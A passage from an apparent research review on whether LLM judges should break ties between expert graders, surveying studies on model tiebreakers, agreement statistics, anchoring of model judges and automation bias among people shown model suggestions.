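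So far no model has a vote, but the guide also lists ways to save the experts time. In one of them, "Verify only", a model writes the first labels and reasons, and the experts "audit and fix them". The guide's reason is that checking a judgement is faster than making one. It doesn't discuss whether experts notice the errors in such drafts.

This tip can undermine the guide's other advice. Developers are supposed to continue only when the experts' kappa reaches 0.61, and to treat a lower kappa as a sign that the rubric is too vague. But if all the experts start from the same draft, kappa will be high whenever they leave it unchanged, even if the rubric is vague. The test of the judge has the same problem, because the judge can score well by agreeing with another model's draft.

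The guide's sample record has one label and one reason for each criterion, under the heading "humanEvaluation", and no field for a model's draft. A record would therefore look the same whether a designer wrote the reason or approved the model's version without reading it. Reducing three grades to a majority also hides whether the decision was unanimous or split 2–1.

The guide includes a good check for projects with a single expert, who grades a random 10% of the samples again a week later without seeing the earlier grades. But the guide is advice, and it contains no data on how many developers follow it.

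### People as arbitrators

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles, with a person deciding when two models disagree. Its benchmark contains 800 claims from reviews of scientific papers, such as a complaint that the authors left out an experiment. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled every claim twice, once using the authors' replies to the reviewer and once using the paper itself. The possible labels were supported, partially supported, not supported and impossible to determine.

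When the two labels differed, a human arbitrator saw the claim, the relevant text and both labels. The team hid which model had given which label and shuffled the order each time. The arbitrator could choose either label or assign a different one:

| | Based on authors' replies | Based on the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed claims | 320 | 341 |
| GPT's label chosen | 158 | 168 |
| Claude's label chosen | 136 | 137 |
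| A different label | 26 (8.1%) | 35 (10.3%) |

(The outcomes in the right-hand column add up to 340, one short of the total.)

In about a tenth of disputes, then, any rule that only chose between the models' labels would have produced a label that the arbitrator considered wrong. Hiding the models' names and shuffling the order of their labels keeps the arbitrator from favouring a particular model or the label at the top. The arbitrator could still anchor on the two suggestions, having seen both before deciding. Someone who graded the claims without seeing the suggestions might have chosen a label that neither model suggested more often.

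When the models used the authors' replies, they disagreed slightly more often about factual claims (41.4%) than about subjective ones (38.2%), such as whether a paper is novel. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues think this is because checking a factual claim often means finding one detail in a long document, and the models may rely on different passages. If that explanation is right, a person who can search the text can settle many of the factual disputes with evidence.

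Whoever settles the disputes does not always determine most of the labels. The arbitrator had the final decision on every dispute, but the models agreed on 480 of the 800 claims (60.0%) when they used the replies and on 459 (57.4%) when they used the paper, and those labels stood without arbitration. In the job-advertisement study, a model had the deciding vote but settled about 1% of the labels.

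Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues at least report these numbers, and also had two people trained in computer science label 300 claims by hand. The benchmark's labels matched theirs on 271 claims, or 90.3%, and only 3 of the 29 mismatches were reversals between supported and not supported. This is reassuring, but the paper doesn't give separate results for labels that the models agreed on and labels that the arbitrator chose. If most of the 29 mismatches were among the labels that the models agreed on, the unreviewed labels would be less reliable than the overall 90.3%.

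It's also unclear which labels the audit tested. According to the text, the 300 claims came from the set based on authors' replies, but according to the results caption, they came from the set based on the paper. The caption is probably wrong, because about 13% of the audited labels were "impossible to determine", close to the 10.5% in the reply-based set and far from the 45% in the paper-based set.

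In the Japanese medical benchmark by Hisada and colleagues, a group centred on physicians settled the contested grades. No model had a vote on them, but models did much of the earlier work. The team adapted a benchmark written for other countries' health systems, and GPT-5.5 proposed Japanese versions of the grading criteria, with sources. A specialist then decided what to do with each proposal. The specialists adopted the model's wording for 80.7% of the criteria, used a plain machine translation for 14.5%, and rewrote 4.4% from scratch.

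Accepting four out of five drafts could mean that the drafts were good, or that the specialists deferred to the model. The team was aware of this risk and had two other physicians review every criterion without knowing whether it came from a translation, the model or a specialist. At least one of them raised a problem with

- 14.1% of the plain translations,
- 6.7% of the specialists' own versions (3 of 45), and
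- 5.0% of the model's proposals that the specialists had adopted.

The specialists' own versions are too few for a firm comparison, and they may have been the hardest criteria to write. But if the specialists had been approving poor drafts without thinking, physicians who didn't know where the drafts came from should have objected to more than one in twenty. Their low rate of objection is much better evidence than a high acceptance rate alone. The hallucination study could have collected similar evidence by hiding the models' output from some of its adjudicators.

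Hisada and colleagues also publish the intermediate wording of each criterion, where it came from, and the physicians' reasons for changing it. Someone who disagrees with a criterion can therefore see who wrote it and reopen the decision.

### The six cases compared

The table covers disputes over labels, except in the row for Huidrom and Belz, where the dispute is between whole evaluations.

| Source | Who decides | What the decider sees | Separate blind grades published? | Share settled by models stated? |
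|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azamnouri and colleagues | Majority of two people and a model | In the review before the final vote, the model's label and evidence | Datasets published; no mention of first-round labels | No; about 1% by reconstruction |
| *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* | Two adjudicators, then a vote that includes two models | The old label and both models' reasons and quotations | No release mentioned | No; at most 5 of 41 and 17 of 100 disputes reached the vote |
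| Huidrom and Belz | Groups of models | The texts and instructions that the human raters had | Average scores for each system | Doesn't apply, since no single grade changes |
| Chrome for Developers | Majority of experts | With "Verify only", a model's draft label and reason | The guide reduces them to one majority grade | No field for it in the sample record |
| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | One human arbitrator | The claim, the source text and two unnamed model labels | Final labels published, with counts of how often the models agreed | Yes: 60.0% and 57.4% |
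| Hisada and colleagues | A group centred on physicians | The two physicians' conflicting grades | Full revision history for the criteria, with reasons | No model settles a grade |

These examples can't show how common each design is. They are also a skewed selection, because the table couldn't include any project that let a model break ties without reporting it.

None of the six evaluations shows a model outvoting physicians or lawyers on a contested grade in their own field. In the job-advertisement study, the model settled disagreements among annotators, and the paper doesn't describe them as having special expertise. The hallucination study comes closest, since two models that agreed could outvote a label based on the work of three experts. Only two of the study's authors could have stopped the models, and they had already read the models' arguments.

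## Whether model judges are right where experts disagree

A model tiebreaker improves the labels only if it is right on contested items more often than the person who would otherwise decide. Few studies measure this, and most report how often a model judge agrees with experts across all items, including easy ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* makes the direct comparison, but on only 28 split items.

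### What overall agreement leaves out

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. Suppose a model judge matches a senior physician's final labels on 85% of all these cases (an invented figure). If it matches every label on which the first two physicians agreed, it matches only about a third of the contested ones, because 77.5 + 22.5 × 0.33 ≈ 85. If it matches 81% of the agreed labels, it matches nearly all the contested ones. The 85% figure is consistent with almost any match rate between these two on the contested cases.

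Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, so a model judge can score high on the agreed cases just by telling good answers from bad.

Developers often defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. For HealthBench, both rates fell between 55% and 75% on the developers' measure. This seems like a fair standard, but with two experts and a pass/fail grade it contains no information about contested items. The experts' agreement on those items is zero by definition. Whichever grade the judge gives, it agrees with exactly one of the two experts, so it scores 50%, as a coin would. If c is again the share of contested items and p is how often the judge matches the experts where they agree, then

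judge–expert agreement = (1 − c)p + c/2

expert–expert agreement = 1 − c

Neither line includes the judge's accuracy on contested items. When 22.5% of items are contested (c = 22.5%), a judge that matches 85.5% of the agreed grades and decides the contested ones by coin toss agrees with individual experts as often as they agree with each other.

Larger panels help less than one might expect. When five experts split 3–2, two of them picked at random agree 40% of the time. A judge agrees with 60% of the panel if it sides with the majority and 40% if it sides with the minority, so even on the minority side it agrees with the experts as often as they agree with each other.

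### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, devised a more rigorous way to decide whether a model can replace human graders. It needs at least three graders and typically 50 to 100 items. For pass/fail grades it works as follows:

1. Set one grader aside, say Dr A.
2. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining graders gave the same grade as Dr A, and what share gave the same grade as the model.
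3. If the model's share is higher, the model wins the item. If Dr A's is higher, she wins. If they are equal, it is a tie, which counts in favour of both.
4. Calculate the proportion of items on which the model won or tied, and the same proportion for Dr A. The model beats Dr A if a statistical test shows that its proportion is greater than hers minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every grader, with a correction for running several tests.
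6. The model passes if it beats at least half the graders.

Calderon and colleagues make this allowance because models are cheaper than people. They set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model's losses to an expert can therefore exceed its wins by almost 20% of items, and the model still counts as an acceptable replacement.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception, a set of chatbot conversations compared by experts, was one of only three datasets with expert graders. Results also varied within a dataset of skin lesion images, where all the models tested passed on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

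Passing the test is evidence that a team could use the model instead of recruiting one more grader from the same pool. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets the best possible score on their measure by always giving the panel's majority grade. The test therefore rewards predicting what the panel would say. Casting a deciding vote is a different task, because when a panel of two disagrees, there is no majority to predict.

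Even with three experts, the formulas give a model nothing to lose on a contested pass/fail item:

| Expert set aside | Model sides with the two | Model sides with the one |
|---|---|---|
| Either of the two who agree | Tie | Tie |
| The lone dissenter | Model wins | Tie |

Only mistakes on unanimous items count against it. Imagine a model that grades 100 items, 25 of them contested. It sides with the lone dissenter on all 25 and gets 8 of the 75 unanimous items wrong. With the allowance for experts, it still beats all three of them comfortably. (Panels of four or more can catch this, because siding with one dissenter against three then costs the model.)

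*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a successor for projects in which different people grade different items. It draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement (alpha) in the mixed panels with agreement in the all-human panels. By default, a model passes if the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%, allowing for chance. Judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, or 95 when each used its best prompting method.

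Some evidence suggests that the newer test tracks accuracy. On one dataset of pictures with known correct labels, eight of the nine model set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people were correct about 94% of the time on those pictures, so the result mostly concerns items that were not in doubt.

This test has much the same weakness on contested items. Three pass/fail grades can disagree no more than 2–1, so replacing a human grade with the model's cannot increase the measured disagreement on an item that is already split. In simulations where graders formed two camps with different standards, a model that followed the larger camp often passed, while one that followed the smaller camp rarely passed when the larger camp dominated. When graders barely agreed, even a model that gave random labels began to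 pass, because the test's allowance grows with human disagreement. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. That rules out running it on the contested items alone, because items chosen for disagreement have below-chance agreement.

### Where models outdo human graders

None of this means that the models are wrong. People make systematic mistakes when they grade, and a model can avoid some of them.

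*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compared how people and models labelled 392 conversations for content moderation, using the same long written definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The definition of harassment alone runs to more than 300 lines, with decision rules and worked examples. In 30.1% of cases, three people did not all agree on whether a conversation showed an intent to commit non-violent crime, compared with 8.4% for three models from different companies. The gaps for the other two categories were much smaller.

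Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models about intent, and found that the people made two recurring mistakes. First, they treated overlapping categories as alternatives, so once they had filed a conversation under financial harm, they did not also count it as non-violent crime. Second, they reacted to alarming wording, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without working through the definition.

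A model deserves the most trust in disputes like this, where a written rule settles the question but the rules are too long for most people to keep in mind. A model can reread all 300 lines for every conversation. If two tired graders disagree because one of them forgot a rule on line 240, a model may well be a better tiebreaker than a third tired grader.

Finding two recurring mistakes doesn't show that the people were wrong in all 91 cases, and the researchers who made the diagnosis had a stake in the definitions. Models can also agree because they share a misreading. Berlin and Swanda treat disagreement between models as a sign that the definition has a gap, rather than counting the models' labels as votes. They then have an AI draft a change, which a person accepts or rejects.

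Models can also help find errors in human labels. Calderon and colleagues cite work by Nahum and colleagues among studies in which models refined existing datasets and sometimes outperformed crowd workers. This supports using models to search for errors, since a person can check each flagged label. It is weaker support for giving models a vote over experts, who are harder to outperform than crowd workers.

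*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge, GPT-5.5, with people who were closer to experts. The 50 participants had graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each participant compared one pair of machine-written research reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual participants on 68% of judgments, while two participants agreed with each other on 58%. It also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

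The judge scored 68% and the experts 58%, which suggests that the judge tracked the group's opinion better than a typical member did. If so, it would have a real advantage over one more expert chosen at random, whose view can be erratic. But the interval around the judge's score runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. A judge that matched the majority on all ten pairs would have scored between 72% and 78%.

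The published figures also reveal something about the close calls. If all five people chose one report or the other for every pair, only two patterns fit the percentages:

| | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs | 3 | 1 |
| 4–1 splits | 0 | 6 |
| 3–2 splits | 7 | 3 |
| 3–2 splits where the judge matched the majority | 5 of 7 | 2 of 3 |

Either way, the result on the closest pairs is too thin to distinguish the judge from a coin.

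### How much depends on which model judges

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with physicians on five tasks, such as naming a diagnosis or planning treatment. Different models often did not push grades in the same direction, as they would tend to if they could reliably identify the right grade. On three of the five tasks, the best commercial model for that task agreed with physicians as often as physicians agreed with each other, but the best model was not the same each time.

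A model judge can be harsh on one task and lenient on another. Claude Opus 4.6 was the harshest of the three commercial models on difficult cases from a medical journal, giving an average score of 71% where physicians gave 88%. On emergency department cases, it was the most lenient, at 82% against the physicians' 78%. On a demanding 19-point rubric, Gemini matched physicians' scores on 68% of responses, while Claude and GPT-5 matched them on about 30%. A team that chooses a model as tiebreaker because it did well on another task therefore cannot know whether the model will raise or lower the contested grades.

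As a partial remedy, Buckley and colleagues also trained a smaller open model on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on all five tasks and reached the physicians' own level of agreement on three. This could help a team apply a panel's standard at scale, but the model learns that panel's standard, including its leniency. Buckley and colleagues suggest that a team could replace one group's preferences with another's by training on different scores. Where panel members disagree, training on their scores gives no reason to think that the model can identify which of them is right.

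Models can agree with specialists about the winner and still disagree about everything else. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare answers from four AI systems to questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each physician worked within their own specialty. Three models then compared the same answers. The models and the physicians generally put the same system first, but the rest of the order often differed. The table gives the average rank correlations with the specialists, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

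| Judge | Correlation with specialists |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |
| Jury of models | −0.067 |

GPT-5.5 did badly partly because it favoured its own answers. These correlations are crude because there were only four systems to rank on five qualities, and reversing two neighbouring systems on one quality moves the average by 0.067. Two physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed about three quarters of the time, depending on the quality, with kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on the fifth. OpenEvidence, the company behind the winning system, also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys. Even so, the results give little support to letting any of these models overrule a specialist.

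Adding more models doesn't solve the problem by itself either. A jury cancels out errors only if its members make different ones, and model judges make many of the same errors. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* that a combination of judges correlated about 30% better with human ratings than individual judges did. But they trained the combination on human ratings, so those ratings determined how much weight each judge's signal received.

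Giving a model an expert role may do little to change its grades. While preparing a study of tutoring transcripts, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between labels depended more on the underlying model than on the expert persona in the prompt. Instructing one model to grade first as a cardiologist and then as an emergency physician is therefore a poor substitute for consulting both specialists. The finding is preliminary, but it led the researchers to use models from different companies.

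Real experts' reasoning helped in the main experiment. Experts labelled cases on which the models disagreed and explained their own labels, and another model used the explanations to revise the written instructions. With the revised instructions, the models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that experts had developed over six months. The gain is substantial for a few hours of expert work, but more than a third of the models' labels still differed from the experts'.

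### A judge that has seen the experts' grades

A tiebreaker model usually runs after the experts have graded, so a developer may be tempted to include their grades in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how an earlier score affects a model's verdict. Eight models scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt included a note that called the answer a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark.

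Seven of the eight models gave lower marks on average, even though the random score contained no information about the answer. The effect ranged from almost nothing to 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The note also described the answer as a revision, which may have caused some of the drop. In a separate test on industry data with human labels, similar notes blocked 48% of error corrections and flipped about 10% of correct judgments towards the wrong label in the note. In the scoring test, neither asking the model to reason step by step nor warning it to disregard the note reduced the total effect.

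An expert's grade, unlike a random score, is evidence, so some movement towards it might be reasonable. But a model that has seen Dr A's grade is no longer an independent third grader. If its verdict is to count as one, it should grade blind, just as the two physicians did. (Whether people are swayed in the same way by a model's verdict is a separate question, which experiments on deference address.)

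### What a medical tiebreaker would need to know

Data from HealthBench suggest that adjusting for how strict or lenient each physician is would do very little to resolve disputes, so a team would still need a tiebreaker. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in grades to consistent differences between physicians and 15.8% to the criterion, which leaves 81.8% at the level of the individual case. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

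The 81.8% is the unexplained share of the variation in whether an answer met a criterion. For whether physicians disagreed, the unexplained share was larger, at 93% to 96%. Medical specialty did little to predict disputes, and numerical representations of the full text predicted them no better than chance. The researchers detected no benefit from grading within one's own specialty, but they could easily have missed one because they had to infer specialties from the cases that physicians graded.

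The disputes may have right answers even though the variation is unexplained. Some of the variation could come from careless mistakes, and some from medical reasoning that the available features don't capture. But the lack of an explanation suggests that no simple rule separates the physician who is right from the one who is wrong, so a tiebreaker would have to judge each case on its merits.

The rubric may not help the model judge much, either. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a single clinical error into otherwise unchanged answers and had a model grade both versions with the same rubric. Across three medical benchmarks, the score often stayed the same. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no noticeable difference. Rubrics worked best when a criterion required the judge to check the specific fact that was wrong, and worst for errors that the rubric's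 writers had not anticipated.

Experts can dispute a grade over something the written criteria don't cover. If Dr B marks down an answer for a dangerous dose that Dr A overlooks, a judge that checks only those criteria has no reason to side with Dr B. Farrow and colleagues found that checking claims against retrieved medical sources caught some of the errors that rubrics missed, but also raised objections to the original answers.

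Clinical reviewers had trouble with these errors too. Twelve of them, including doctors and medical students, judged whether the inserted error in each of 117 pairs of answers would change the diagnosis or treatment, with two reviewers per pair. They agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Since they answered "yes" about 80% of the time, chance alone would produce agreement of about 68%, so kappa is only about 0.03. Comparing a tiebreaker with one reviewer would therefore not be a reliable way to evaluate it on this question.

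### Disputes with an answer and disputes without one

Some disputed items have a correct grade that more careful work would uncover. For others, competent experts could defend more than one grade, a situation Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy.

When a dispute has a right answer, a model can be very useful. It might find a sentence that one physician overlooked, identify a wrong dose, or cite a rule in the grading instructions. A physician who can check this evidence may correct her own grade, and the dispute ends without a vote. If the model gives only a verdict, the project has to trust that it found the right answer, and the studies of agreement give little basis for that trust.

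Some disputes have an answer that nobody can determine yet because the case leaves out information, such as how suddenly a headache began. A model can point out what is missing, but it would be guessing if it chose "met" or "not met". It is better to add the detail to the case and have both physicians grade it again.

Where more than one grade is defensible, there is no single correct grade for a model judge to find, but it can still be consistent. If it always interprets the urgent-care criterion the same way, it treats every chatbot alike, which is useful for comparing them. But its interpretation then sets a policy on what counts as good advice, perhaps without anyone noticing. Physicians could get the same consistency by choosing an interpretation themselves and adding it to the rubric for the model to apply, much as Berlin and Swanda turn unresolved cases into written rules.

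Experts can help tell these cases apart by marking every grade they would accept instead of only the one they prefer. Suppose Dr A prefers "met" but would accept "not met", while Dr B would accept only "not met". They are recorded as disagreeing, but both would accept "not met", so they need no tiebreaker. If both would accept either grade, forcing a single label suggests a certainty that neither has. If each rejects the other's grade, someone has to ask them why, because they may have read the answer differently or may hold different standards for it.

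## Experiments on whether graders defer to a model's verdict

Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a model judge gives different scores when its prompt includes an earlier score. Experts may be influenced in the same way. Many projects show them the model's grade and ask them to confirm or correct it, so Dr B might see "met" beside the headache answer and change her own grade from "not met". She might do this because she noticed something she had missed, or because she deferred to the model.

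### Anchoring, automation bias and rubber-stamping

Two known effects could make a grader defer to a model's verdict. The first is anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, which can come from a colleague's grade or a machine's. The second, automation bias, is specific to machines and can make people adopt a system's errors and overlook what it overlooked. Dietz describes the result in evaluation projects as a "Rubber-Stamp Effect", in which people under time pressure believe the model instead of checking it.

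High agreement with a machine doesn't prove that people accept its output without checking it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a report on RisCanvi, software that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, yet fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Even so, officials who studied every file would also agree with it most of the time if the software rates most prisoners as low-risk and is usually right about them.

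To detect deference, an experimenter needs to know what the expert would have decided alone and whether the machine was right. If an expert's own pass/fail grade differs from the model's, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert switches to the model's grade | An error corrected | A correct grade lost |
| Expert keeps her own grade | Good advice unused | A model error resisted |

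Ignoring good advice is also a failure. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls the tendency to reject such advice "algorithmic aversion".

Some experiments don't record what people would have decided alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the model's wrong suggestion. That count includes mistakes the trainees would have made without any suggestion.

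### Crowd workers who saw a model's labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how a model's suggestions change the reference labels people produce. They hired 410 crowd workers, who made over 7,000 annotations. The workers mainly labelled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers could attach any of 20 labels to an excerpt, such as "Basing decisions on data". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label entered the reference set if at least three chose it.

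A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen. In the control group, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested were chosen by a majority of workers, compared with 81–87% in the groups that saw the suggestions. The share chosen by all five workers was 8% in the control group and 38% in the group that saw the labels already highlighted.

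Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels, using a measure called F1. For one label, it is

F1 = 2 × matches / (times the model used the label + times the reference set used it)

F1 is 1 when the label is on exactly the same excerpts in the model's output and the reference set, and 0 when they have no labeled excerpts in common. Suppose GPT-4 attaches a label to 20 excerpts and the unaided majority attaches it to 10, with 7 in common. F1 is then 14/30, or 0.47. If a majority who saw GPT-4's suggestions attaches the label to 18 excerpts, with 15 in common, F1 is 30/38, or 0.79.

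Those invented counts reproduce the actual averages. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama 3.1, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen its suggestions. Each model's labels were the same in both comparisons. Each worker took part in only one condition, so practice between rounds can't explain the difference.

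Anyone who used the labels for research would also get different results. "Basing decisions on data" was the least common reason for a vaccine decision in the control group, with 4 excerpts, but it tied for second most common among people who saw GPT-4's list, with 19.

Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds in the control group, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They reported more confidence in their answers, but did no better on questions that tested whether they understood the task.

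These people were not experts. Their unaided agreement was low to medium, so some of them may have been guessing, and a suggestion can sway a guess more easily than a considered opinion. GPT-4 may also have improved some labels and made others worse, but without an independent answer key, the experiment can't show how many of each. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists might depart from a model's suggestions more readily.

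### Judging before or after the machine

Dietz recommends that people act before the machine makes any suggestion. Agudo and colleagues tested this order with members of the public who judged criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three cases, with witness testimonies, and judged them with help from a supposed AI system. The system's advice was correct in the first two cases but contradicted the testimonies in the third.

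One group saw the advice, confirmed or modified it, and then gave a judgement of its own. The other group gave its own judgement first. The options were a high, medium or low probability of guilt. The results for the third case were:

| | Judged first (74 people) | Saw wrong advice first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct | 49 (66.2%) | 28 (36.8%) |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the advice | 32 (43.2%) | 26 (34.2%) |
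| Ended up with the wrong advice | 10 | 15 |
| Ended up with "medium" (by subtraction) | 32 | 35 |

People who judged before seeing the advice were far more accurate at first, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw it. The remaining difference (43.2% versus 34.2%) was not statistically significant. A blind grade therefore preserves a record of the grader's own judgment, but the machine's verdict may still influence the final grade if the grader can revise it after seeing that verdict.

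Few people adopted the wrong advice outright. Many more chose "medium", which suggests that they compromised between the testimonies and the machine's advice. Experts could defer in the same way on a rubric with partial credit. An expert might raise a score from 3 to 5 after a model gives 8, and checking only for scores identical to the model's would miss this.

The second experiment had 260 people, nine cases and clearer testimonies. People who had already seen wrong advice again gave less accurate judgements, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. As in the first experiment, judging before seeing the advice made no significant difference to the final verdict. Only about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right after seeing the wrong advice. Correct advice improved judgements in the first experiment but not in the second.

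Agudo and colleagues chose lay people partly because earlier work had found that professionals behave similarly in this kind of task. That earlier finding is a reason to take the result seriously, but the study didn't test physicians grading medical answers.

### Teachers who graded with a model judge

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested raters in a situation closer to that of Dr A and Dr B. Twelve raters from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and teaching experience, scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They scored everything blind in the first round. In the second, they saw scores and reasons from EduPanel, a model judge built on Google's Gemini, then stated how far they agreed with each score and could revise their own.

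Agreement between the raters rose from an alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. Their average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the 86 EduPanel scores that the researchers had not altered.

A researcher had set those reference scores after reading EduPanel's comments, among other evidence. When Dong and colleagues used references calculated only from the blind scores, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. The study also had no control group that scored the videos a second time without the model, so some of the gain may have come from practice or a second look.

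A real gain could occur even if the model is no better at grading than the raters. Two equally good graders who make different mistakes usually do better when they take each other's scores into account, because some of the mistakes cancel out. EduPanel's error against the blind consensus was 0.85, about the same as the median rater's 0.87. A colleague's scores might have helped just as much, and an experiment could test this by showing some of the raters those scores.

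To test whether raters would notice errors, Dong and colleagues replaced some of EduPanel's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. Screening left 26 valid planted errors. Raters scored their agreement out of 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as disagreement. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of EduPanel's correct scores. They disagreed with 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

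The raters missed more than half of the planted errors, which is a poor result for a safety check. But raters can miss an error in the model's score without copying it into their own. They revised only 21% of their own scores where there was a planted error and 17% where EduPanel was right, which is good evidence against wholesale deference.

It is less clear how often the planted errors pulled people in the wrong direction. Dong and colleagues report a "misdirection rate" of 17%, which they describe as a share of the revised scores. That would be about 11 of the 312 ratings. But they compare it with a figure calculated from all ratings, revised or not. If the 17% is also a share of all ratings, about 53 of the 312 moved towards a planted error, and most of the revisions made the scores worse.

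The procedure also made it easy to resist the assistant's verdict. Raters had already committed to a score, revising it was optional, and the instructions warned that the assistant could be wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of experiments with non-experts, such warnings reduced how much people adopted a machine's bias. Raters who are shown a draft grade and a "confirm" button, without a warning, might defer more.

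### When the judge helps to set the reference scores

EduPanel also shows what can happen when an adjudicator reads a model's comments. Dong and colleagues ran the same judging procedure with a GPT model in place of Gemini. They then measured both judges against the average of the blind human scores (after dropping the highest and lowest) and against the researcher's adjudicated scores:

| | Error against blind consensus | Error against adjudicated scores |
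|---|---|---|
| Gemini judge, whose comments the researcher read | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| GPT judge | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The two judges are almost equally far from the blind consensus. Against the adjudicated scores, the Gemini judge looks much better and the GPT judge looks worse. If adjudication had only removed random human error, we would expect both to improve. This suggests that the researcher moved the reference scores towards the Gemini judge, whose comments were available. In the hallucination study, the adjudicators also read model reasons, but these came from both models, so neither model could serve as an outside comparison.

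However, the same numbers could arise if the Gemini judge had pointed out real mistakes that everyone else missed. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed DNA replication in a stage called Prophase I, but replication happens before the division begins. The Gemini judge flagged the error. All 12 teachers who rated the video blind had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one of them commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. An adjudicator who followed the model here was right to do so.

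Dong and colleagues found at most 16 such cases, where the adjudicated score was well away from the raters' average and closer to the judge's. They call this an upper bound because some of the cases may be ordinary disagreements. The adjudicated score differed from the judge's in 47% of all cases, so the researcher didn't always follow the judge. The GPT judge received only sampled frames of each video, so it may have missed real problems that Gemini could detect.

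Both explanations are probably partly true. Estimating how much each contributes would require a second adjudicator who never sees the model's comments. Dong and colleagues list this as future work.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Much of the experimental evidence on experts comes from radiology, where a biopsy or later scans can establish who was right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

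| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. People often cite this classic result on automation bias among experts without two caveats. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the researchers invented the AI system. The experiment therefore measured reactions to supposed advice rather than to a product in use. The researchers also had no unaided readings for comparison, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so nobody can tell how many of the same mistakes the radiologists would have made alone.

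In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these (about ten) when working alone and 39% (between five and six) with the AI.

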